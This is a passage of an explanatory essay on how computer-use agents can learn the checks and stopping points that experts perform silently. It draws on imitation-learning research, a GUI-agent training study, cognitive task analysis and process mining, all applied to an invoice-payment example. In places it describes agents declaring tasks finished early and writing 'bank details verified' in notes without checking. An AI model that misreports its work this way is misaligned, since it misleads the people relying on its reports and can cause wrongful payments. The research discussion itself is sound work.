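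A second example used five slot machines. The best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chose the best one in 60% of rounds. In two of three 20-round runs, an imitator that took its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. When the imitator learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

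Suppose the clerk types the amount only after finding that the bank details match. In her recordings, a typed amount then means that the details match. If an agent types the amount without checking them, the chance of a match is still 98%, but a model that treats the typing as the clerk's will put it at 100%. Similarly, if narrated recordings contain the line "bank details verified", an agent may learn to write it in its notes and then act as though somebody had verified them.

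More demonstrations don't fix this. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would mix cases in which the expert knew different things, and the learner can't separate them without some assumption about what she knew. Ortega and colleagues also say the problem is negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact so clearly that the agent's own actions add little information about it. A red banner reading "bank details do not match" would be clear enough.

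Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, give conditions under which history can make up for information only the expert has. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout the task and be detectable from later observations. The learner must be able to recover from early mistakes and must train on its own runs. Under these conditions, it can eventually match the expert's average performance, which plain cloning is not guaranteed to do. In one of their tests, a simulated animal had to run at a target speed that only the expert could see, while the learner was told whether it was running too fast or too slow. Adding the last five steps of history made a cloned policy perform worse, but caused no sharp decline in a learner that trained on its own runs with the expert supplying the right actions.

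An invoice payment meets these conditions only until the agent presses Pay. If the supplier complains a month later that no money has arrived, the complaint reveals the hidden fact, but the agent can't undo the payment. And if a colleague settled the matter by phone and left no record, a longer history of the screen wouldn't show it, so the agent would have to ask.

Current agents may also see less history than their traces contain. In *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and three universities give their agents the current screenshot and the previous three. The only record the agents have of older steps is the text they wrote themselves. If an agent saw the bank details six screens ago and didn't write them down, it can no longer compare them with anything.

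### Training on the agent's own mistakes

The experiments so far mostly used small networks that knew little beyond their demonstrations. The StepFun study shows that errors also spread in large models that operate a desktop. The researchers took 142 OSWorld-Verified tasks that the model Qwen3-VL-8B had failed, let it take the first steps again, and then handed over to another model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 80% of the tasks when it took over after one step, but only 47% after twenty. The researchers attributed the drop to accumulated mistakes that even a strong model couldn't undo. Some weaker models did better with a later handover, apparently because the earlier steps had brought them to the right part of the software.

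Failures tended to begin early in a run, and they fell into four recurring types:

- **Early done:** the agent declares the task finished when it isn't.
- **Fixation:** it repeats an action that isn't working.
- **Hallucinated affordance:** it looks for a menu, setting or command that doesn't exist.
- **Scope misjudgment:** it understands the general request but uses the wrong function or dialogue box.

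An agent that stops too soon has skipped the check before declaring the work done.

To correct these failures, the researchers let the agent make its own mistakes and then show it how to recover. The agent first attempts each training task several times. Gemini 3 Pro compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill file containing a plan, the important parts of the screen, known traps and criteria for success. The agent then starts again without the file, takes between 1 and 20 steps and often gets into trouble. The same model then receives the file and tries to finish the task.

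If it succeeds, the steps after the handover become training data, along with ordinary successful runs. The earlier steps remain as context, but the agent doesn't learn to imitate them, and including them as actions to copy made the results worse. After training, the agent works without the file. Three fairly small models improved substantially on OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
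| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| STEP3-VL-10B | 24.1% | 53.2% |

These scores are well below the 78.7% the same paper lists for GPT-5.5, but the gains are large and extend to recovery. On the 142 failed tasks, the two Qwen models' average success after a handover rose from about 19% to 39% and 50%.

Completion checks seem to account for part of the improvement. In the first round of training, the researchers added the sections of the skill file one at a time. The plan raised the score by 1.4 points, the list of important screen elements by another 1.4 and the traps by 0.5. The success criteria, which tell the agent what it should see before it finishes, came last and added 2.5, though their contribution might have been different in another order.

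None of this teaches an agent to abandon a task. A person completed each of the 1,432 training tasks before it entered the collection, to confirm it was possible. A continuation then had to pass an automatic test of the final state and a review by a language model, which removed accidental successes and unsafe operations. A run that stopped because bank details didn't match would fail a test that checked for a payment, as it would in the Fara-1.5 pipeline.

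Training against early finishing could increase missed stops. If an agent has learned to continue until the screen meets its success criteria, it will continue with a mismatched invoice until the payment appears on the list. The researchers report success rates by type of application, but not separately for tasks an agent should abandon, so their results don't show whether this happens. Their agents have a command for ending a task and reporting failure, but the researchers selected training runs in a way that left no examples of when to use it.

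## Asking experts what they check and when they stop

The most direct way to recover a missing check is to ask the person who makes it. The invoice clerk might mention comparing the bank details, but she might just as easily list only the four steps in the recording. Psychologists have spent decades looking for better ways to ask. Their interviews and exercises are called *cognitive task analysis*, a term for any structured attempt to find out what people notice, judge and decide as they work.

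### Why experts leave things out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't say how they do it. Writers usually call this *tacit knowledge*, though many also use the term for things an expert could say but hasn't.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished knowledge that people merely leave unspoken from knowledge that is hard to put into words. People leave knowledge unspoken because they want to keep it secret, assume that the listener already has it, or don't realise that it matters. The knowledge that is hard to put into words includes bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, and things a person learns only by living among other people, such as how to cycle through a city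 where everyone relies on local habits about who gives way.

The clerk compares bank details without saying so, but that check can be stated in one sentence that an agent can follow. She may also stop when an email from a supplier "doesn't sound like him". An interviewer could write that down as a stopping rule, but it would be of little use to an agent that had never read the supplier's other emails.

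Practice can hide even knowledge that would be easy to state. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) explain in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* that a learner starts with facts she can recite and gradually turns them into a procedure she performs without conscious attention. She gets faster but becomes less aware of the separate steps. She can still leave this automatic mode when she needs to. *The medical pause* describes doctors who handle routine cases on "autopilot" and switch to slower, more deliberate thinking when a problem is unfamiliar.

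If the clerk works this way, she will remember mismatches much better than matches. Comparing two identical account numbers takes a second and requires no further action, while a mismatch leads to a phone call and a late payment. An interviewer will therefore probably learn more by asking about an invoice she stopped than by asking how she pays invoices.

### How much they leave out

The best-known measurement concerns cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it. They then interviewed the three teachers and three other surgeons, drew up a reference list of 46 steps, and went back to the films to see what the teachers had left out:

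| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

In the interviews, the experts first described the operation from memory and covered 44% of the list on average. The interviewer then prompted them with specific questions, which raised coverage to 66%. Even with prompting, the experts left out about a third of the steps on average.

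The 73% figure rests on little data. With five decision steps and three teachers, there were only 15 chances to mention a decision, and the teachers missed about 11. One more mention would have cut the figure to 67%. The reference list is also a problem because it came from the same kind of interview the researchers were evaluating. Any step that comes out only in an interview therefore counts as an omission by the teachers, whether or not a student needs it.

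A teacher may also leave things out on purpose, to avoid overwhelming a beginner. In their earlier study of colonoscopy, Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The surgeons mentioned 43%, 38% and 25% of the 16 decision points that later interviews produced. Several of the 16 points could give a surgeon reason to stop, such as whether the bowel is clean enough, whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, and how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. This study has the same weaknesses as the later one, and a single analyst did all the interviewing and scoring.

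Chao and Salvendy (1994) had a better basis for comparison because they recorded what six expert programmers did while finding and fixing faults, then asked them to explain their methods. An individual programmer's explanation covered about 41% of the diagnostic actions, and all six explanations together covered 87%.

Pooling experts clearly helps, but less than one might hope. If each expert mentions a given item with probability p, independently of the others, then n experts all miss it with probability

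(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.41 and n = 6, the six programmers should have covered about 96% of the actions. They covered only 87%, presumably because some actions are hard for everyone to put into words. Clerks may likewise all leave out a check that they make without thinking.

It may also be easier to complete a list of actions than a list of decisions. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* describes a study of inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein. The study started with published descriptions and one interview, followed by a survey of 13 more people. The survey added no new actions, but it supplied most of the 39 decision points on the final list. An interview with one clerk might similarly establish how to pay an invoice but miss most of the reasons for not paying it.

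Medical papers tend to repeat these results with too much confidence. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) states that experts may leave out up to 70% of the components and decisions a task requires, but cites only the cricothyrotomy study. It is safer to say that experts commonly leave things out, including decisions, and that nobody knows the typical rate for office work.

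Some evidence suggests that recovering the omitted material helps learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, asked six trauma surgeons about the equipment and main steps of cricothyrotomy, the reasons for and against operating, the conditions attached to each decision, and the standards for success. They built a lesson from the answers and randomly assigned 12 learners to it and 14 to the usual lesson. Surgeons who didn't know which lesson each learner had taken then watched the learners operate on a model. Those who took the new lesson scored 17.75 out of 19 on average, compared with 15.14 for those who took the usual one.

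The learners also rated their confidence in 14 abilities from 0 to 10. The groups differed most on recognising when not to operate (9.00 against 5.14), even though the usual lecture also covered that subject. This is encouraging for stopping points, but the ratings measure only confidence. Every item on the scoring checklist concerned an operation that goes ahead, so nobody tested whether the learners would actually decline to operate. One of the interviewed surgeons also taught the new lesson, which may account for part of its success. The table of confidence ratings gives group sizes of 10 and 21 instead of 12 and 14, which the paper doesn't explain.

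### Interviews about real cases

Gary Klein and his colleagues published the *critical decision method* in 1989. Klein studied firefighters, nurses and others who make consequential decisions under time pressure, and he found that they could say much more about a particular incident than about their work in general. The interview goes over one incident several times:

1. The expert recalls a difficult case in which her experience made a difference, and tells it from start to finish.
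2. The interviewer repeats it back, puts the events in order, and marks each moment at which she made a decision or changed her view of what was going on.
3. At each of those moments, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she took it to mean, what she expected next and what else she considered doing.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if this sign had been absent? What would a beginner have done?

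The whole interview can take up to two hours (Militello, 2026, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*). The third and fourth passes matter most for finding stopping points. The third brings out what triggered the expert to stop, and the fourth shows how much the facts would have had to change for the expert to continue.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses who care for premature babies. Experienced nurses sometimes recognise an infection before laboratory tests confirm it, but when asked how, they tend to attribute it to intuition. By taking them through specific cases, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter compiled a list of 70 cues, 25 of which did not appear in the medical research or training literature of the time. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein gives the example of a tiny baby who cries every time a nurse lifts it to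 be weighed, and one day doesn't. A recording of the nurse's actions would not contain this cue, because the cue is the absence of the baby's cry.

Militello reports that an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. This is a reasonable test of whether the cues made sense to other experts, but it doesn't show how well each cue predicts infection. She also cites research in which people described the same incident in the same way three and five months later, which is reassuring, although people can repeat the same mistake.

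Paying invoices produces few dramatic incidents. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia*, a study of how doctors decide whether to examine a patient's stomach with a camera, used the *routine critical decision method*, a version that keeps the expert talking about a recent, ordinary case. The clerk needs to be interviewed about both an ordinary payment, which shows where she looks, and a stopped one, which shows why. Medical researchers have mostly studied routine events, which were the subject of 64 of the 80 studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed. Another 13 dealt with challenging events, and only three with rare events or anomalies.

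The critical decision method takes practice to use well, partly because new interviewers struggle to get a suitable incident from the expert. The US Navy wanted a method its course designers could use without training in psychology, so Laura Militello and Robert Hutton developed *applied cognitive task analysis*, which they published in 1998.

The interviewer begins with a *task diagram*. The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking, and the interviewer concentrates on those. In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer then asks for short examples of different kinds of expertise, such as noticing something that others missed. For each example, the interviewer asks what cues the expert used and where a less experienced person might have gone wrong. In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a prepared case and then explains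 what she noticed and did at each important event. After interviewing several experts, the interviewer combines the results in a table of the hardest judgements, with the cues, strategies and likely errors for each.

For the clerk, the method needs two changes. Comparing two account numbers isn't difficult, so she wouldn't pick it out in the task diagram, and the interviewer would move on. A better question would be which step she can't undo. The second change is to start with two of the knowledge audit's optional questions when looking for stopping points. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* reproduces both. The one most likely to reveal a trigger is about a time when the expert "spotted a deviation from the norm, or knew something was amiss". The other is about equipment that gave a misleading reading.

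To evaluate the method, Militello gave psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop. Twelve of them then interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Raters who didn't know how each student had conducted the interviews found that the material was relevant, accurate and mostly about thinking rather than physical actions. So beginners can learn the method in a day. But the raters didn't assess what the students had missed, which matters more for a learner without any checks.

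### Thinking aloud and watching the recording

An interviewer can have the expert talk while she works instead of asking her afterwards. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the theory of *thinking aloud* in *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). The expert says whatever is going through her mind, as if she were alone and talking to herself. The interviewer doesn't ask for reasons, and says only "keep talking" if the expert goes quiet.

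Ericsson and Simon argued that people can voice thoughts they are already attending to without altering them, although speaking may slow people down. But explaining each action is an extra task, and it can change how a person works. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, while asking them to explain themselves tended to improve their performance.

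If people can voice only what they are attending to, as the theory holds, thinking aloud will miss checks that have become automatic. The colonoscopy results fit this, since the surgeons talked throughout and still left out more than half of the decision points. The narration Anthropic asks of people who record a skill has the same limitation. Asking the clerk to explain each click as well might get her to mention the bank details, but it might also make her check things she normally ignores. That would be fine for writing instructions but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how she actually works.

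With video, an interviewer can let the expert work without interruption and ask questions later. The interviewer plays back the recording, pauses it at chosen moments and asks what she was looking at and thinking. The recording helps her remember. Dias, Zenati and Conboy (2021), in *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, showed short video clips of heart bypass operations to nine experts, including surgeons, anaesthesiologists and the specialists who run the heart-lung machine. Their answers yielded 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls, 38 strategies and 23 critical communications. The study didn't compare this method with interviews without video, so the clips may not account for all of these findings.

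Anyone building an agent from demonstrations already has the video. A good place to pause it and question the expert is just before each commit action, when they have finished checking and can still stop. But the paused screen can suggest answers. If it shows both sets of bank details, the clerk may say she compared them because she now sees that she should have.

### When surgeons slow down

Experts can slow down without stopping completely. Between 2007 and 2009, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons for about an hour each, and observed five liver and pancreas surgeons for 147 hours across 29 cases. Experts do most of their work automatically, and the researchers wanted to know how they manage to pay closer attention when something might go wrong. The researchers called this "slowing down when you should".

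Sometimes the surgeon stopped operating altogether. More often she kept operating but asked for the music to be turned off, cut short a conversation or concentrated harder. These are all responses to the same kind of trigger, but only a complete halt would look like a stop in a trace of her actions. The others would show up as a slight change of pace, if at all.

*'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010) distinguishes between slowdowns a surgeon plans and those prompted by a surprise. Before an operation, she may know that she will need to slow down near a particular duct, or in an area where the patient has had surgery before. Interviewers can ask her to list these planned slowdowns, and the list can go straight into a skill file. Surprises are harder to collect because she often can't name them until they happen, so interviewers have to gather them from past cases one by one.

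The clerk plans to take care when pressing Pay on every invoice, but can't plan for a strangely worded covering email. An interview that asks only "when do you slow down?" will mostly bring out the planned moments. Watching somebody work, as Moulton and colleagues did in the operating room, can catch the unplanned ones, but it takes a lot of time (147 hours in their study).

### Pointing and calling

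Japanese railways make checks visible as part of the job. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows, and railway staff do the same with speed limits, doors and timetables. This practice, called *pointing-and-calling*, is meant to keep people attentive during routine work.

In a laboratory experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute in the 1990s, people made errors in 2.38% of actions when they neither pointed nor called, and in 0.38% when they did both, an 84% reduction. The task was simple button-pressing, so the results may not carry over to a driver's cab. New York subway conductors point without calling. Before opening the doors, they point at a striped board that is opposite the middle of the train when it has stopped in the right place.

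Pointing to values and reading them aloud during a recorded demonstration makes an implicit check explicit. A clerk could put her cursor on the account number on the invoice and read out the last four digits, then do the same with the supplier record. A microphone would capture the comparison even if the recorder discarded the cursor's path. Reading out the digits is also better evidence of a check than ticking a box, because she can't read out a number she hasn't seen.

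This works only for checks that somebody has already identified. A railway has to decide which signals its drivers will point at, and an accounts department would have to know that bank details matter before asking the clerk to read them out. Reading them out also makes her more careful than usual, so an agent could learn well from her demonstration, but it would be a poor measure of how she normally works.

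### An interview for the invoice clerk

A short interview about the invoice task can combine these methods. The interviewer should start by playing a recording of one ordinary payment up to the moment before the clerk presses Pay.

1. "What had you looked at by this point?"
2. "What could have been on the screen that would have kept you from pressing Pay?"
3. "When did that last happen? What did you notice first?"
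4. "What did you do with that invoice, and who had it next?"
5. "What had to happen before anyone could pay it?"
6. "What if only one digit had been different? What if the supplier had emailed to say it was changing banks?"
7. "What would somebody in their first week have missed?"
8. "Are there any invoices where you don't look?"

Only the sixth question mentions bank details, and the interviewer asks it only after the clerk has brought them up. If the first question were "Do you compare the bank details?", she would probably say yes whether she did it every day or hardly ever, because yes is obviously the right answer. The third question moves her from what she would do to what she did, as in the critical decision method. The last is meant to bring out exceptions, which people seldom volunteer because they can sound like confessions.

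Her answers might lead to the following entry in a skill file:

> Before pressing Pay, compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier record. If any digit differs, or if the record has no account number, do not pay. Leave the invoice open and send it to the accounts supervisor, who will ring the supplier on the phone number in the record. An email from the supplier does not count as confirmation. Pay only after the supervisor has confirmed the account and updated the record.

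The first two sentences contain the check and its trigger, which the clerk could have given when answering the second question. The rest required further questions. Without the fourth question, an agent might close the invoice as it would a duplicate, and nobody would phone the supplier. Without the sixth, it might accept an email announcing the new account, even though a fraudster would send the same thing.

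*BC Protocol* (2026), which pairs experts in conversation to produce training data for language models, argues that older interview methods suited the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s because those programs ran on if-then rules, whereas language models learn from reasoning in ordinary language. This is a fair point about training data, but if-then rules are still useful for stopping points because the agent needs a condition and an action, and a reviewer can test both.

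The main drawback is the trained analyst's time, which Sullivan and colleagues put at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of focused expertise. The clerk's task takes only a few minutes, so it would need far less, but a company with several hundred procedures could not analyze all of them this way. It would make sense to begin with those that contain a commit action.

### Do people know why they do things?

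Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised the standard objection to such interviews in 1977, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured those on the right, with 40% choosing the far-right pair and 12% the far-left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

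Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their own behaviour and instead give a plausible explanation, much as an outside observer would. If the clerk does the same, an interviewer will hear a convincing account of careful work and have no way of knowing whether it is true.

One reply is that the shoppers had to identify a cause, while the clerk can report what she looked at. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about where their attention is and what they plan to do, so "What did you look at?" is a safer question than "Why did you pay it?" Ericsson and Simon add that people have less room to invent when they voice thoughts as they occur than when they give reasons a week later. Neither reply fully covers a check so automatic that the clerk does it without noticing. For such checks, the interviewer has to rely on cases where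 the check failed and the clerk had to notice it.

The objection also matters less for teaching an agent than for psychology. The clerk may say that she compares bank details to prevent fraud, when she does it because her first manager insisted. The agent needs only the rule, which is still correct even though her explanation is wrong.

A false rule is more worrying. She may describe the company's official policy instead of her own practice, and say that she checks every invoice when she checks only the large ones. An agent that followed her account would be more careful than she is, which would be an improvement for bank details. Elsewhere, a rule that nobody follows would make the agent stop unnecessarily, for example if the policy required a manager's signature on payments that everyone has been making without one for years. The interviewer can compare her account with past cases, or show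 her an invoice with a planted fault and see whether she does what she said.

### Language models as interviewers

If trained interviewers are the expensive part, a language model could replace them. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) reports 246 completed interviews of 16 questions each, in which the software adjusted its questions to how much the person seemed to know. The interviews were about how employees use language models at work, so the answers were opinions and experiences rather than procedures.

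Models also seem to be competent at the mechanics of interviewing. In *LLMREI* (2025), a chatbot based on GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews about what people wanted from new software, and made about as many interviewing mistakes as human interviewers do. But the interviewees were playing roles, so the chatbot didn't have to uncover habits formed over years.

This applies even more to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), in which a model tried to piece together knowledge scattered across an organisation by questioning its employees. It recovered 94.9% of the information, but the employees were simulated and could state everything they had been given. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could find the right person and ask the right question, but not whether it could help someone describe a habit.

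The most discouraging evidence comes from Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten broad questions about their lives and personalities and a few follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas. A second model tried to predict their choices from the transcripts:

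| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

An hour of interviewing had made essentially no difference. Su and colleagues then had another model examine the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews had revealed what people were like, but when the model checked all 782 combinations of person and question without seeing the answers, it found only nine in which the person had said something explicit about that kind of situation.

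Deciding whether to pay an invoice is a much narrower matter than a dilemma about conflicting values, which has no correct answer. The clerk's interview also asks about the exact decision the agent will face. Su and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using short scenarios that resemble the target decision and questions about past behaviour instead of ideals. But in their data, a fixed set of more concrete questions, including one about a time when the person broke a rule, did no better than the model's improvised follow-ups. Interview questions apparently have to be very close to the decision itself.

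Researchers can also skip the interview and have a model study what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide for responding to pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 examples of pupils' mistakes, with replies from both novice and expert tutors, and asked it to write its own guide. They then gave one of the two guides to each of several people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, and had GPT-4o score their replies out of 10. The model's guide closed the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the interview-based one.

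The title overstates that result. The model's guide made novices sound 0.8 points more caring, because it included separate steps for acknowledging a pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement. The difference between the guides on usefulness was not statistically significant. Tutoring is also a favourable case for learning from behaviour, because a tutor's decision is visible in her reply. The clerk's check doesn't show in her recorded payments, so a model that studied only those would have to guess at it. A model that interviewed her could pause the recording before Pay and ask what she was checking.

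## Finding decisions and hidden steps in event logs

An interview depends on what the clerk remembers and chooses to mention. Her company's payment software keeps a record of her work that depends on neither. Like most business software, it produces an *event log*, a table of recorded work events, each with at least a case, an activity and a time. Here each invoice is a case:

| Case | Activity | Time | Amount |
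|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Open invoice | 09:02:10 | $400 |
| 101 | Open order | 09:02:31 | $400 |
| 101 | Enter amount | 09:02:50 | $400 |
| 101 | Press Pay | 09:02:58 | $400 |
| 104 | Open invoice | 09:20:05 | $7,200 |
| 104 | Open order | 09:20:24 | $7,200 |
| 104 | Enter amount | 09:20:41 | $7,200 |
| 104 | Send to supervisor | 09:21:30 | $7,200 |

*Process mining* means using such logs to work out how people carry out a procedure. Its main advantage for recovering checks is that nobody chooses which cases to record. Demonstrations usually leave out stopped invoices, but this log has a row for every invoice the clerk sent to her supervisor.

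### From event log to process model

A process-mining program groups the rows by case and sorts them by time, which turns each invoice into a sequence of activities. It then records which activities directly follow which. The *α algorithm*, one of the oldest methods, marks A as leading to B if B sometimes comes directly after A but never the reverse. If each sometimes comes directly after the other, it marks them as separate steps that can happen in either order.

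The output is a *process model*, often a Petri net. In this diagram, boxes stand for activities and circles for the states between them, and a token moves from circle to circle as the case proceeds. A circle with two or more arrows leaving it is a *decision point*, because the token can follow only one of them. The invoice log has a decision point after "Enter amount", where the next activity is either "Press Pay" or "Send to supervisor".

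That is also the clerk's stopping point, but it appears in the model only because the log includes both outcomes. If the log contained only payments, the model would be a straight line of four boxes and would not show that she had a choice.

### Fitting a rule to a choice

The model shows that the clerk sometimes stops, but not why. *Decision mining* looks for a rule that predicts which branch a case will take. *Decision Mining in ProM* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) describes a program that treats each decision point as a classification problem. The program trains a decision tree on past cases to predict each case's branch from what the log had recorded about it by the time it reached that point. In the paper's example, an insurance company gives some claims a full check and others a simpler check of the policy. The tree shows that a claim gets the full check only if it is for more than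 500 and the policy is "normal" rather than "premium".

For the clerk, the training table might look like this:

| Invoice | Amount | Supplier | Bank details | Next activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $400 | Established | Match | Pay |
| 102 | $2,500 | Established | Match | Pay |
| 103 | $900 | New | Match | Pay |
| 104 | $7,200 | Established | Differ | Send to supervisor |
| 105 | $1,100 | Established | Match | Pay |
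| 106 | $6,800 | New | Differ | Send to supervisor |
| 107 | $5,100 | Established | Match | Pay |
| 108 | $300 | Established | Match | Pay |

Roughly speaking, the program looks for the column that most reduces its uncertainty about the next activity. It measures uncertainty in bits, where p is the share of cases that take each branch:

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

The clerk stopped on two of the eight invoices, so the uncertainty starts at 0.81 bits. Splitting the invoices by type of supplier removes only 0.07 bits. Splitting them by whether the bank details match removes all 0.81, because the clerk stopped on every mismatch and paid every match. But splitting them at $6,000 also removes all 0.81, since the two stopped invoices happen to be the largest, so the program has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

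Now suppose invoice 109 is for $9,400, its bank details match and the clerk pays it. The uncertainty about whether the clerk pays an invoice is now 0.76 bits. Dividing the invoices by whether their bank details match still removes all of it, while the best division by amount removes only 0.46 bits. The log can now separate the two rules because it includes a large payment with matching bank details.

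This example makes the method look better than it is, because the table already has a column for whether the details match. A real log is more likely to have two columns of account numbers. De Leoni, Dumas and García-Bañuelos point out in *Discovering Branching Conditions from Business Process Execution Logs* that the original program can only compare a variable with a constant, as in "amount > 500". Given two account numbers, it could at best memorise the accounts on the stopped invoices, which wouldn't help when a fraudster used a new account. Their method first searches for relations between variables, such as equality, and gives those to the decision tree as well. Even so, both numbers have to be in the log. If the supplier record is in a different system, somebody has to join the two, and they probably won't think to do that unless they already suspect that bank details matter.

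The program also has to ignore anything the clerk recorded after her decision. A "reason for referral" box that she fills in when she stops would predict every stop, but it would still be empty when an agent has to decide whether to stop. In *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, Rozinat and van der Aalst accept that a person still has to judge which columns are relevant and what they mean.

In another example from that report, an organisation sends out survey forms, and each either comes back or times out. The fitted rule is that forms sent by letter or shortly before Christmas are often late. This is useful to know, but nobody decided that those forms should be late. Decision mining finds whatever predicts the next event, which may not be a reason anyone acted on.

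*Discovery and Simulation of Data-Aware Business Processes* (2024) refines the method by replaying each case through the model, capturing the data before and after every decision point, and fitting a separate tree to each branch. It also estimates the share of cases that take each branch, which would be 2% for the clerk's stops.

Rules can also change during the period a log covers. If the company raised the limit for a second signature from $5,000 to $10,000 in June, a tree fitted to the whole year would mix the old rule with the new one. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) describes a program that keeps fitting rules as events arrive and checks for falling accuracy, new data fields and changes in how often cases take each branch. An agent's builder could use it to detect when a skill file has gone out of date.

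### When the log and the procedure disagree

Logs have missing rows, and people do things out of order. *Decision Discovery in Business Processes*, by de Leoni and Mannhardt, describes a bank whose staff should verify a loan application before assessing it. One application in the log goes straight from request to assessment. Another was assessed first and failed verification two days later. A simple program might wrongly use the late result to explain the assessment. It might also reuse an old result if a customer renegotiated the loan and nobody verified it the second time.

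The remedy is an *alignment*, which matches each recorded sequence with the closest one that the model allows. If the clerk's log has no row for opening the order, the alignment looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Open invoice | (no row) | Enter amount | Press Pay |
| Model | Open invoice | Open order | Enter amount | Press Pay |

If a step has no row in the log, the program marks the information from that step as missing. If the log has a step at a point the model doesn't allow, the program ignores that step's result. Discarding every irregular case instead would leave too few cases in many logs. The alignment can't show whether the clerk missed a check by skipping the order page or visited the page without the software recording it.

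*Conformance checking* uses similar comparisons to measure how closely people follow a written procedure. One common score, which Wen, Wang and colleagues, in *Mining Process Models with Prime Invisible Tasks*, use to test their models, replays each case and counts the tokens that the program has to add or that remain at the end:

fitness = ½ (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ (1 − left over ÷ produced)

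Suppose the clerk pays 1,000 invoices and skips the order page on 100 of them. A complete case consumes and produces five tokens, counting the ones at the start and end. A case without the order page consumes and produces four, with one missing and one left over. The totals are 4,900 consumed and 4,900 produced, so the fitness is 1 − 100/4,900, or 98%. Despite the high fitness, the clerk can't have compared the bank details on a tenth of her payments, because she sees the supplier record only on the order page.

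Different actions can also share a label, such as "Close invoice" for both a finished invoice and a duplicate. An analyst would have to tell them apart by the events that came before.

Builders of process models often remove rare paths, assuming they are recording errors. The clerk stops on 2% of invoices, so a frequency filter could easily remove her stops. In *Data-driven Process Discovery*, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues propose keeping a rare path if the case data predict it. A random recording error should be about equally likely on any invoice, but all 20 of the clerk's stops are on invoices with mismatched details. De Leoni and Mannhardt note that analysts looking for risk or fraud are often most interested in these rare but predictable paths.

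Sometimes no rule separates the branches because the deciding fact isn't in the log. For example, a supplier might have phoned that morning to query an invoice. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe a method for this situation that fits a second decision tree to the cases the first one got wrong, and allows the rules for two branches to overlap. Where the rules overlap, an agent can learn only that either action is possible. But an interviewer can ask the clerk about the short list of invoices in the overlap, which are probably the ones on which she used information from somewhere else.

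### Invisible tasks

In process mining, an *invisible task* is a step that exists in the process model but not in the event log. Wen and colleagues give three reasons for such steps. Some only route a case from one activity to another, without anyone doing anything. Some are real work that the software never records. Others reflect people skipping or repeating steps in ways that the model's designers left out to keep it simple.

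A program can infer some of these steps from the order of the others. If a log contains the sequences A–B–C and A–C, the α algorithm builds a model that can't produce A–C. Wen and colleagues' version, α#, adds a hidden step that bypasses B. It can also add a step that sends a case back to repeat something, or one that switches it to another branch. They tested it on 96 small artificial logs, and its models could reproduce all 96, compared with four for the original algorithm. α# also succeeded on ten real logs from a company in Xiamen, China. These results assume that the log contains every pair of activities that can directly follow each other.

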